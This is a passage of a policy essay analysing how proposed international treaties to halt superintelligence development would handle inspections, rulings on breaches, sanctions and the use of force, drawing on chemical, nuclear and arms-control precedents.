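The audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty cover only developers the auditors already know about. An AI safety institute might search an undeclared site in its own country if its government gave it the power, but a foreign institute would need a right of entry under the treaty. The plan for MAGIC does not specify enforcement rules, so it has no procedure for dealing with a government that refuses entry.

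### The chemical weapons rule that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for these inspections, came into force in 1997. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The procedure is slower than MIRI's. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, may dispute the boundary of the site, and has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them in. It must begin recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive.

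These periods total five days, long enough for about 2,300 H100s to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Delay matters less in chemical inspections because chemicals tend to leave traces on walls and in soil. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nuclear inspectors also take environmental samples. A training run leaves no residue in an empty building, so MIRI's drafters had good reason to shorten the wait.

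No member had used the procedure as of June 2026, according to Scher, even though the United States has repeatedly accused other members of breaking the convention. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the chemical weapons agency to test samples in England but did not demand an inspection in Russia. The procedure may still have deterred some violations, but its record can't show how many, or how well it would work against a government that resisted.

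### North Korea, 1993

Nuclear inspectors once demanded entry to suspected sites against a government's wishes. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had probably done so several times. American satellite photographs then showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. North Korea had apparently tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both sites, and American officials showed the photographs to the agency's board.

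North Korea refused and announced in March that it was leaving the NPT. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production and put off the question of the two sites for years. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

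Scher and colleagues cite the case as a precedent for inspections based on members' intelligence. The intelligence gave the agency specific places to visit, and other governments learned a good deal from the refusal about what was there. But the agency had no way to compel access, and the suspected government gained years. The freeze made some of that delay tolerable, because plutonium production needs a reactor that outsiders can watch. But a government that refused AI inspectors for even two months could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in that time with about 200 H100s.

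### Why governments hesitate to ask

Since then, the IAEA has not demanded a special inspection over a government's objections, not even in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. Governments do accept routine inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, estimates that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But a challenge inspection is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent, perhaps wrongly. The accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and it can expect a demand for an inspection in return.

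Suppose that exposing a real violation is worth *B* to the accuser, that an inspection which finds nothing costs it *K*, and that inspectors always recognise a violation. It should ask for an inspection if it believes the site is illegal with a probability above

K / (B + K).

If exposing a violation matters as much to a government as avoiding the embarrassment of a mistaken accusation, it waits until it is more than 50% sure before accusing. If exposure matters twenty times as much, 5% is enough. Governments that feared a superintelligence would probably be much less reluctant to accuse than they have been over chemical weapons, since one missed site could be a catastrophe for them too.

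Under the MIRI draft, though, some of the risks of requesting an inspection would be greater. To persuade the Council to approve an inspection in China, American officials would have to show their evidence to Chinese officials, who could then look for its source. A false accusation might also convince Beijing that Washington was preparing to leave the agreement. A government that thought the danger from AI was remote would weigh these risks much as it does for chemical weapons.

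Making inspections routine would probably help more than urging governments to be brave. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military transparency, a state must accept up to three inspections of its territory a year. For many years governments carried out dozens a year, and a request caused little offense because everyone made them. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 inspections, and the Council must approve each request. The draft could have the same effect as the Vienna Document if members had a right to those 20 inspections.

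### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The strongest objection to surprise visits is that inspectors might learn things unrelated to the treaty. A suspected data centre could hold military plans, customers' private data or an unreleased model worth billions of dollars. A rival could also invent a suspicion to get inside. In 1984 the United States called for inspections at any time and in any place to enforce a ban on chemical weapons, but by 1991 it was asking for weaker ones to protect its own secret sites.

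The compromise was "managed access", which allows the host of a chemical inspection to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. These rules suit a search for chemicals, but an AI inspection has to examine the computers themselves, so a host that could log them all off could lawfully hide the evidence.

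The MIRI draft has no comparable list of what a host may cover. It gives the host a say in who enters, and requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. These protections depend heavily on the inspectors' discretion, which a Chinese general would have little reason to trust.

Inspecting in two stages would protect more of a site's confidential information. The inspectors could first count the chips, with screens turned off and unrelated equipment covered. If they found fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, they would leave without reading any files. If they found more at an undeclared site, the breach would already be clear, and the owner would have a much weaker claim to privacy when the inspectors asked what the chips had been used for. At a declared military site, however, the count would not show whether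 there was a breach, and the host could still cite national security to keep its files closed.

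## Ruling on a breach and settling disputes

Even when inspectors can count the chips, governments may disagree about whether there has been a breach. Suppose an inspection in Brazil finds 15 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings. The MIRI draft requires members to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and treats chips as one cluster if they are "physically co-located". It gives three servers in the same building as one example, but sets no distance for separate buildings. The owner may have misread the rule or tried to get around it, and somebody has to decide whether Brazil is in breach.

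### From a complaint to a ruling

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any member can raise a concern. If Japan objected to the two buildings, it would notify Brazil and share its concern with the CTB's Director-General and the Executive Council. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If Japan was not satisfied, it could ask the Council to help settle the matter and request a further inspection. The Council could have the CTB compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The United States and China would then decide by consensus whether Brazil had broken the agreement.

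Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused ten days to explain. They chose five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and they suspect that even five may be too many. A violator would need about 1,200 H100s to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in ten days and about 2,300 to finish it in five, so the shorter deadline nearly doubles the number of chips needed to finish before an answer is due.

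The later stages of the convention's procedure have no equivalent in Article XI. A member that gets a poor answer through the convention's Executive Council can demand a better one or ask for a group of experts to study the question. After 60 days, or sooner in an urgent case, it can request a special session of all members. An accused member can also ask the Council to clear up a suspicion about its conduct.

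Under Article XI, by contrast, the Council has no deadline, so a complaint could stay undecided indefinitely. Only the member that complained has an express right to ask for a ruling, so Japan could leave its accusation against Brazil unresolved by not asking for one. The Council does not have to give reasons, and nobody can appeal. The September 2025 version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same steps and deadlines but involves more governments. A majority of the fifteen-seat council could find a breach, and the conference of all members would consider any compliance matter the council reported to it.

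### What the accuser has to prove

The MIRI draft requires "credible information" before a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" before a member uses force, but it sets no standard of proof for a ruling. A member may use force without waiting for a ruling, so it could launch an air strike on evidence that the Council would consider too weak to establish a breach.

How much proof to require depends on which mistake would be worse. If a false finding costs *F* and a missed breach costs *M*, the Council should find a breach when it thinks the probability is above

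F / (F + M).

If a false finding and a missed breach are equally harmful, the threshold for finding a breach is 50%, roughly the standard in civil courts. It rises to 95%, closer to the standard for a criminal conviction, if a false finding is nineteen times worse, and falls to 5% if a missed breach is nineteen times worse. How harmful each error is depends on what the finding leads to. Switching off a data centre for a week does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong, but attacking a nuclear power could start a war. It would make sense to set a low standard for temporary restrictions and a much higher one for anything irreversible.

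The chemical weapons agency has used a standard somewhere in between. In 2018 its members created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the team names a party when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the party was responsible.

Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, which makes that aim much easier for an accuser to establish. Without the presumption, the accuser would probably need documents and witnesses that the accused controls. The accuser still has to prove that the run took place, that it exceeded the limits and that the CTB had not authorised it.

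A court would be unlikely to shift the burden of proof like this unless the treaty required it to. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, and Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The judges held in 1949 that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt, because Albania also controlled most of the evidence. Britain won because the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing.

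The MIRI presumption could catch people who made an honest mistake. A university may own 16 H100s without declaring them. If its researchers let a training run continue for 15 days, they would pass 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the level at which they need approval, and their government would arguably have to answer for an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft does not specify whether the government could rebut the presumption by handing over the code and the model, but a final text should allow this.

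The presumption also applies only to the training limits in Article IV, so it misses serious breaches such as hiding chips (Article V) and conducting banned research (Article VIII). Suppose inspectors find 50,000 hidden H100s and the operator has erased every record. The breach of Article V would be obvious, but Article XII permits force only against activities "aimed at" superintelligence, so a government that wanted to justify force would still need evidence of what the chips were for. A violator that expected inspectors would therefore have an incentive to destroy all traces of training and admit to the chips. Extending the presumption to large undeclared clusters would remove this incentive.

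### When institutes disagree about a pause

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the AI safety institutes could pause a training run if they judged the risk unacceptable, even if the developer had obeyed every rule. The institutes might well disagree in good faith about the risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally consider model evaluation an immature science, or even an "art". Nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm, so two competent institutes could test the same model for different dangers and reach opposite conclusions.

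The rule for combining the institutes' opinions would matter as much as the tests. Scholefield and colleagues list seven institutes or similar bodies. Suppose all seven test a model, and each has a 70% chance of raising the alarm if the model is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe.

| Alarms needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
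| **1 of 7** | Over 99% | 79% |
| **3 of 7** | 97% | 15% |
| **4 of 7** | 87% | 3% |
| **7 of 7** | 8% | Under 0.01% |

Requiring all seven institutes to agree would make the power to pause almost useless, and letting any one of them use it would stop most safe models too. Requiring three to raise an alarm looks like a good compromise, but these figures are valid only if the institutes make independent mistakes. If they all used the same tests, their combined judgment would be little more reliable than that of a single institute.

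Drafters could set a lower bar for an urgent, temporary pause than for a lasting one. For example, any three institutes could pause a training run for 30 days, after which it could resume unless a majority had confirmed the pause. A false alarm would then delay the developer by a month.

Agreeing in advance on what counts as proof would also help. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's suggestion to start with a result that would convince policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. If governments had agreed beforehand that a certain result would trigger a pause, a developer could criticise how the researchers ran the trial but could hardly dispute what the result meant. But such trials take time, and nobody can safely run one to test whether a superintelligence would escape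 human control.

The framework convention suggested by the Centre for International Governance Innovation would probably produce many disputes of this kind, because it sorts AI by level of risk instead of compute. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* lists possible institutions, including a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. The MIRI draft gives both political decisions and rulings to its Executive Council.

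### A council or a court

Miotti's treaty requires governments in dispute to consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, in accordance with Article 33 of the UN Charter. That article lists mediation, arbitration and courts among the options, but both sides have to agree on one, so the accused government can refuse any forum in which it might lose.

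The plan for MAGIC leaves the rules for ruling on breaches and settling disputes for later, but its members would need them. For example, governments could disagree over whether a developer had really built a large model for a narrow task, which would make the model legal.

*A Narrow Path* includes a judicial body among its Phase 1 institutions, which would have to withstand rogue development by private groups as well as by states. The court would therefore need jurisdiction over companies, whereas the ICJ hears cases only between states. The monitoring body should be able to sue as well, because a small country might not bring a case against a large trading partner. The court's judgments would need to be binding, and national authorities would have to be ready to enforce them, since a court has no police of its own. Governments would have no such body during Phase 0.

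Getting powerful states to accept a court's jurisdiction would be the hardest part. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, whether for that dispute, through a treaty, or by a general declaration. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take disputes to the ICJ, but it requires both sides to agree. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China has no such declaration in force. An AI treaty could make consent a condition of membership, so that a government could not refuse once accused of a breach.

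Even a state that has accepted a court's jurisdiction in advance can disobey its orders or withdraw. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights by joining a protocol. In 1999 Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the American authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The judges ordered a delay within a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. The United States left the protocol in 2005, after losing that case and a similar one brought by Mexico.

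The case also shows that a court can act quickly when it has to. The judges issued their order in a day but took until 2001 to reach a final judgment. An AI court could likewise order a data centre to shut down at once and hear the full arguments later. A council of two governments could rule within hours if both agreed, but it might never rule if they disagreed, and either government could veto a finding against itself.

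The CTB's engineers would give the Council more technical knowledge than most judges have, though a court can appoint experts. A court's main advantage is that it must explain its decisions. If it ruled on the two Brazilian buildings, owners everywhere would learn how far apart their chips had to be. *A Narrow Path* aims to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, which would give a court time to clarify many such rules. A council that gave no reasons could treat the same arrangement as legal in a friendly country and illegal in an unfriendly one.

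Secret intelligence is a better argument for a council. Governments can share it privately with a few officials, whereas a court normally lets the accused see the evidence and challenge it. In the Albanian case, Britain refused to give the judges certain naval orders because they were secret, and the judges did not hold the refusal against Britain. British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who challenge secret evidence on a person's behalf but may not discuss it with them, but China would be unlikely to trust a lawyer whom the United States had cleared.

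Untested intelligence can be badly wrong, as American claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003. And under the MIRI draft, an accuser could not share intelligence with the Council privately if the accused were one of its two members. A safer rule would let governments use intelligence to choose where to send inspectors, and base the ruling on what the inspectors found. The accuser would not have to reveal its sources to the court, and the accused could answer the evidence against it. This would work only if the accused could not block the inspection.

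Drafters could also divide the work between a council and a standing panel of engineers and lawyers. The panel might have ten days to rule on whether a breach had occurred, and the council would then decide how to respond. The United States and China would still control the response but could not prevent the panel from publishing its finding. They could, however, stop the panel from working by refusing to appoint members. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in this way, and the body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Letting panel members serve until their successors were appointed would make this harder.

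### Misunderstandings and deliberate cheating

The United States and the Soviet Union had no outside judge to rule on their disputes either. They took complaints about their missile treaties to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private and was good at clearing up ambiguities. When the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos were blocking its satellites' view, the Americans made the shelters smaller. The commission had much less success with a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States detected the radar by satellite in 1983, but Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

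The Brazilian buildings could be a case like the shelters. If the owner made an honest mistake, Brazil would lose little by registering the chips as one cluster, as long as every other country had to do the same. The dispute would then be close to a coordination problem, and members would probably follow a ruling even if it carried no penalty. Almost any of these procedures could settle it if it gave a clear answer.

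A government hiding a training run already knows the rule, and it can meet every deadline without revealing anything. In October 2021, 45 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention formally asked Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten-day deadline, but it asked questions of its own instead of giving an explanation that satisfied them.

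In such a case, a finding is useful mainly to the other governments, which have to decide whether to act on it. They are more likely to accept the consequences of acting if they can examine the evidence. The September 2025 text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would give every member enough information to check a finding against a declared run, but the November draft guarantees the CTB's information only to the United States and China. A Japanese minister might therefore have to decide whether to cut off trade with an important partner based on evidence that only those two governments had seen.

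## Sanctions and force against a state in breach

If the Japanese minister is convinced that a trading partner has broken the agreement, the MIRI draft permits but does not require a response. Possible penalties range from extra monitoring to air strikes.

### The penalties in the MIRI draft

Once the Executive Council has found a violation, Article XI lets it order more monitoring of the offender, restrict its AI activities, or make it give up AI hardware. The Council can only recommend harsher measures, namely sanctions and Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. If the offender refuses to give up its hardware, the Council has to ask other members for help.

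Confiscating only a state's undeclared chips would be a light punishment. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so 200 of them, enough to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two months, would cost about $6 million. Confiscation would stop the work, but the Council would have to take declared chips as well to deter it. The draft seems to allow this, since it sets no limit on how much hardware the Council may demand.

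The draft also has no scale of penalties. Retaliating against a whistleblower, leaking a whistleblower's name and misusing Protective Actions all lead to the same list of penalties as a hidden training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member's rights to be suspended, an intermediate penalty that the draft leaves out. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office. Most members of the MIRI coalition would have no vote to lose, but they would depend on the coalition for access to new chips, so suspending that access would hurt them more than suspending voting rights.

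Researchers could face punishment too. Besides the national penalties for banned research, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider making a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China is a member, so national courts would have to try most cases. A government that had ordered the research would be very unlikely to prosecute its own scientists.

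### The penalties in the other plans

Miotti's treaty sets no penalty for a state that breaches it. It requires each member to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, which most governments would read as a duty to police their own developers. Members must report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but any permanent member could veto either step.

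*A Narrow Path* is much tougher on companies. Its national regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences permanently, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. These powers would give a firm good reason to comply, but they are no use against a government that runs the project itself or tells the regulator not to act.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the same difficulty, because its main sanction, a pause, falls on the developer. A government that overruled its own safety institute would lose nothing by doing so. Scholefield and colleagues do list incentives, alongside auditing and verification, among the five processes an agreement depends on. The plan for MAGIC leaves penalties and its other enforcement rules for later.

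### Article XII, clause by clause

MIRI's early plan *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* mentioned destroying infrastructure as a possible response to violations. Article XII of the November draft puts this into treaty language.

A member may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a state (member or not) or anyone else is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence, or is about to. These actions are meant as a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But a member may skip those steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a description that fits almost any training run.

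Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate. They may include cyberattacks, the seizure of chip clusters, military strikes on AI hardware, and physically disabling the facilities that support it. Proportionality does little to limit force when the harm to be prevented is human extinction, so the article adds firmer limits. An attacker may not use these actions to take territory or resources, change a regime, or pursue wider military aims. The attacker must also limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a looser standard than the existing laws of war.

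The attacker must also publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the activities and assets it targets, and sets the conditions for stopping, though it may delay publication until security permits. This duty fits badly with Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. The worm worked because Iran didn't know about it, and neither the United States nor Israel, its reported creators, has officially acknowledged it.

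The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Meanwhile, other members promise not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. That promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the target would probably decide for itself that the attack on its data centre did not meet them.

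After an attack, the Executive Council reviews it and can punish the attacker if the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. The United States and China can each veto a finding against themselves, so the review would restrain only the other members.

No member needs approval before acting. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for resolving disputes will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Members also don't have to help. In MIRI's summary of Article I, members are to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against non-members, and the September version has the same either-or wording in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article I*, so a country can comply by doing nothing.

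### Who pays for the punishment

Most governments would rather other countries imposed the sanctions. China accounts for about a fifth of Japan's trade, so cutting off trade with China would badly hurt Japanese firms. If the sanctions stopped a dangerous project, every country would benefit, including those that kept trading with China.

A simple model shows how this can leave a breach unpunished. Suppose any one of *n* governments could stop the violation alone at a cost *k*, and that stopping it is worth *v* to each of them. If each government holds back with probability *a*, acting and waiting are equally attractive to it when the cost equals *v* times the probability that none of the others acts:

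k = v·a^(n−1).

The probability that nobody acts is then

a^n = (k/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If the burden of punishing a violation is half the benefit, two governments leave it unpunished 25% of the time and ten governments 46% of the time. Punishment becomes less likely as membership grows because each government relies more on the others to act.

The model also supports the MIRI side. If stopping the violation is worth a hundred times what it costs, all ten governments fail to act only 0.6% of the time. A government that expects a superintelligence to kill its whole population won't worry much about lost exports. But sanctions, unlike a single air strike, usually need many countries to take part, and some will not share that fear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's share of India's oil imports rose from almost nothing to about a third, because other countries' sanctions had made Russian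 oil cheap.

Sanctions are also slow. In the earlier deterrence example, a state earned 3 a month if it complied and 5 a month if it cheated, until punishment began. If the other members take three months to detect the breach and agree on sanctions, and the sanctions take another year to take effect, they deter cheating only if they cut the cheat's payoff to about −5. Sanctions have hurt few economies that much, and the training run would have finished long before they took effect.

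An embargo on chips and chip-making machines would be cheaper for most members, since only a few countries sell them. Those sellers could ask the others to share their losses through a compensation fund. Under the UN Charter, countries that suffer unusual economic harm from sanctions can consult the Security Council, but they aren't guaranteed any money. An embargo wouldn't affect chips already installed, and its effect on China would shrink each year as China's own chip industry grew.

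### Sanctions that start automatically

If governments are reluctant to punish a breach, drafters can make penalties take effect automatically unless someone stops them. The UN Security Council did this with Iran in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. The resolution lifted earlier UN sanctions but let any participant in the deal report serious non-compliance. After a report, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. No permanent member could block their return with a veto, because a veto would only defeat the resolution extending relief.

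Britain, France and Germany reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's fifteen votes and needed nine. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, even though two permanent members opposed them.

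Russia and China declared the move invalid and refused to enforce it. Iran, which had agreed in early September to resume nuclear inspections, abandoned the agreement within months. The voting rule bypassed the veto, but it could not force other states to stop trading with Iran or force Iran to readmit inspectors. States also disputed who could use the rule. When the United States tried in 2020, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it had given up the right by leaving the deal two years earlier.

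A similar rule would improve the MIRI draft. If the CTB's engineers reported a serious breach, members would have to stop selling chips to the offender after 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus to let sales continue. The offender's vote alone could not block the embargo. The rule would have to require the engineers' report, because if an accusation were enough, the United States and China could each impose an embargo on the other at will. Thirty days is long enough for about 390 H100s to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would deter cheating but would not stop a run already under way.

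Drafters could also fix the size of penalties beforehand, such as the loss of ten declared chips for every hidden one. Alternatively, members could place money under joint control when they join and forfeit it if they break the rules. Nobody would have to give up trade to collect a deposit, but it would have to be enormous to matter to the United States or China. In discussing withdrawals, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of the two countries equipping chip clusters with killswitches that either could use. This would make punishment fast and inexpensive, but each government would worry about the other using the switches in an unrelated crisis.

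### What international law allows without a clause

If a treaty specifies no penalties, its members can still rely on general international law. A state may refuse to sell chips or issue visas unless it has promised otherwise in another agreement. Most of the milder steps listed in Article XII therefore need no legal permission.

Parties can also respond to a breach by suspending the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a "material breach", which is a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or an unjustified rejection of the treaty. The other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all parties. A state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Under treaties where one party's breach radically changes the position of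 all the others, such as disarmament treaties, any other party can suspend its own obligations. The United States never joined the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

A cap on AI training fits the disarmament rule well, but suspending it would free more countries to train large models. Retaliatory tariffs hurt the offender and can be lifted once both sides want to stop, whereas retaliating by training large models could produce the superintelligence that the treaty was meant to prevent. In February 2019, the United States suspended the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles because of a Russian violation. Russia suspended it a day later, and the treaty ended six months after that.

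Countermeasures are more useful, because they let states punish a breach without committing the same one. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, an injured state may temporarily ignore some of its other obligations to the offender to make it comply. For example, the injured state might freeze the offender's assets or suspend an aviation agreement. It must normally ask the offender to comply first, and the measures must be proportionate, as reversible as possible, and free of any threat or use of force.

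Governments disagree about which cyberattacks are countermeasures and which are uses of force. Switching off a data centre remotely for a week might count as a countermeasure, but wrecking its chips probably would not. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment.

To use force legally, a government needs the Security Council's authorisation or a claim of self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack. They often cite an 1842 letter in which Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

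| Response to a breach | Lawful without a special clause? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing to sell chips** | Yes, unless another agreement forbids it | Sellers lose money |
| **Freezing state assets** | Usually, as a countermeasure | Slow to take effect |
| **Suspending the AI treaty** | Yes, after a material breach | Others may start training too |
| **Disabling a site remotely, without damage** | Disputed | The target may repair it quickly |
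| **Destroying chips** | Only in self-defence or with Security Council approval | May start a war |

Article XII stretches the concept of self-defence a long way, because a training run is not an armed attack and the country responsible may have no wish to harm anyone. Defenders of the clause could answer that waiting for an attack makes no sense if a superintelligence would leave nobody able to respond. Israel made a similar argument in 1981 after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it said would soon have been too dangerous to attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

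### Can a treaty authorise a strike?

A member that signed Article XII would arguably have consented to an attack on its territory. Consent can make foreign military action lawful, as when a government invites allied troops to help fight rebels. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But the Union's Assembly must decide to intervene, whereas Article XII lets any member act alone.

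Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent years in advance to the use of force against it. The UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and a treaty is void if it violates a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not exempt themselves. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggressive force such a norm. Some argue that force is not aggressive if the target agreed to it. Others reply that a government that objects to an imminent attack has withdrawn its consent.

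A 1960 treaty on Cyprus shows how a right to intervene can go wrong. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had created. In 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invoked that right and invaded. It took more than a third of the island, and its troops are still there. Article XII of the draft AI treaty forbids permanent occupation, but the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of intervention, and nobody could make Turkey leave.

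The law on non-members is clearer, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that hasn't agreed to it. Even with Article XII, the coalition would need the Security Council's approval or a convincing claim of self-defence to lawfully bomb a data centre in a country that had never joined. The article would still matter politically, since members would have promised each other not to retaliate. With American and Chinese support, the coalition might get the Security Council's approval if Britain, France and Russia did not veto it.

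### Why the MIRI drafters want force in the text

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty could omit force, as similar agreements often do. They include it because deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences of a violation, and because a written clause can limit when and how states use force. They argue that governments would attack a project they believed could kill everyone whether or not a treaty mentioned force, so the treaty might as well set some conditions on its use.

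In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), David Abecassis argues that deterrence alone won't be enough. He thinks some powerful actors will want superintelligence so badly that no threat can deter them, so the others will have to make it impossible for them to build it. He compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. These alliances formed to defeat an enemy, and he thinks an AI coalition must be ready to do the same.

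Sanctions cannot deter a state that expects a superintelligence to make it too strong to punish, but destroying its chips would still stop it from building one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that some governments might go ahead with development even if most others understood the danger.

The comparison works much better for threats from outside the coalition than for cheating within it. Abecassis finds it plausible that one of the two leading countries would be fairly confident that superintelligence means disaster, while the other would be just unsure enough to pause. The less worried country would be more likely to cheat later, and the coalition would then have to fight one of its own leaders. China's wartime truce between Nationalists and Communists was fragile in this way. In January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the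 country, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army and killed thousands.

In a related objection, a reader of *The Coalition* on LessWrong wrote that it would be very risky for the United States and China to fight each other over AI, but much less risky for them to keep it from countries further behind, as Washington and Moscow once did with nuclear weapons. This approach would protect the two countries from everyone else but would not help other members if one of the two cheated.

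### The risks of using it

A strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. If a site has a 20% chance of producing a catastrophe, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it, the strike removes 10 percentage points of risk. If a nuclear war would be just as bad, the strike makes sense only if the chance of causing one is below 10%.

That result depends heavily on how one compares the two disasters. For someone who considers extinction ten times worse than a nuclear war, the strike's expected harms and benefits would be equal if war were certain. Yudkowsky made a less extreme version of this argument in TIME in 2023, when he wrote that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The reasoning is valid if the probabilities are right, but a frightened government working from secret intelligence will often get them wrong.

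A strike on a suspected violator could hit the wrong target. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because a soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made a large share of Sudan's medicines, and Washington never produced convincing evidence that it had made anything other than medicines. A data centre would be even easier to misjudge, because one training a forbidden model looks from the outside like one running a legal model.

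Force can also end the inspections that a treaty depends on. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent for Protective Actions. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. Scher and colleagues also cite the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing seriously damaged the known sites, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

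One reply is that these dangers exist anyway, and that Article XII at least requires an attacker to explain itself and stop when the threat has passed. This is persuasive for a government that has already decided to attack, but the clause can also influence that decision by giving hawkish officials a legal argument and a promise that other members won't retaliate. It might also make the treaty harder to ratify, because legislators would have to approve a text that allows foreign governments to bomb their country. Some supporters of a ban emphasise other tools. An essay in the magazine Persuasion suggests that members could respond to an outside project with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

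There may be more time to check the evidence than the article's emergency exception implies. The drafters set the 10^24 limit low, so crossing it would not usually mean that a superintelligence was days away. If building one took a thousand times the limit, 100,000 H100s would need about 116 days. A final text could require a public finding by the CTB's engineers before any physical attack, with an exception only if the attacker could show that waiting a few days would have been too late. Temporary measures, such as remotely cutting off a site's power, could be held to a lower standard.

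### Sabotage without a treaty

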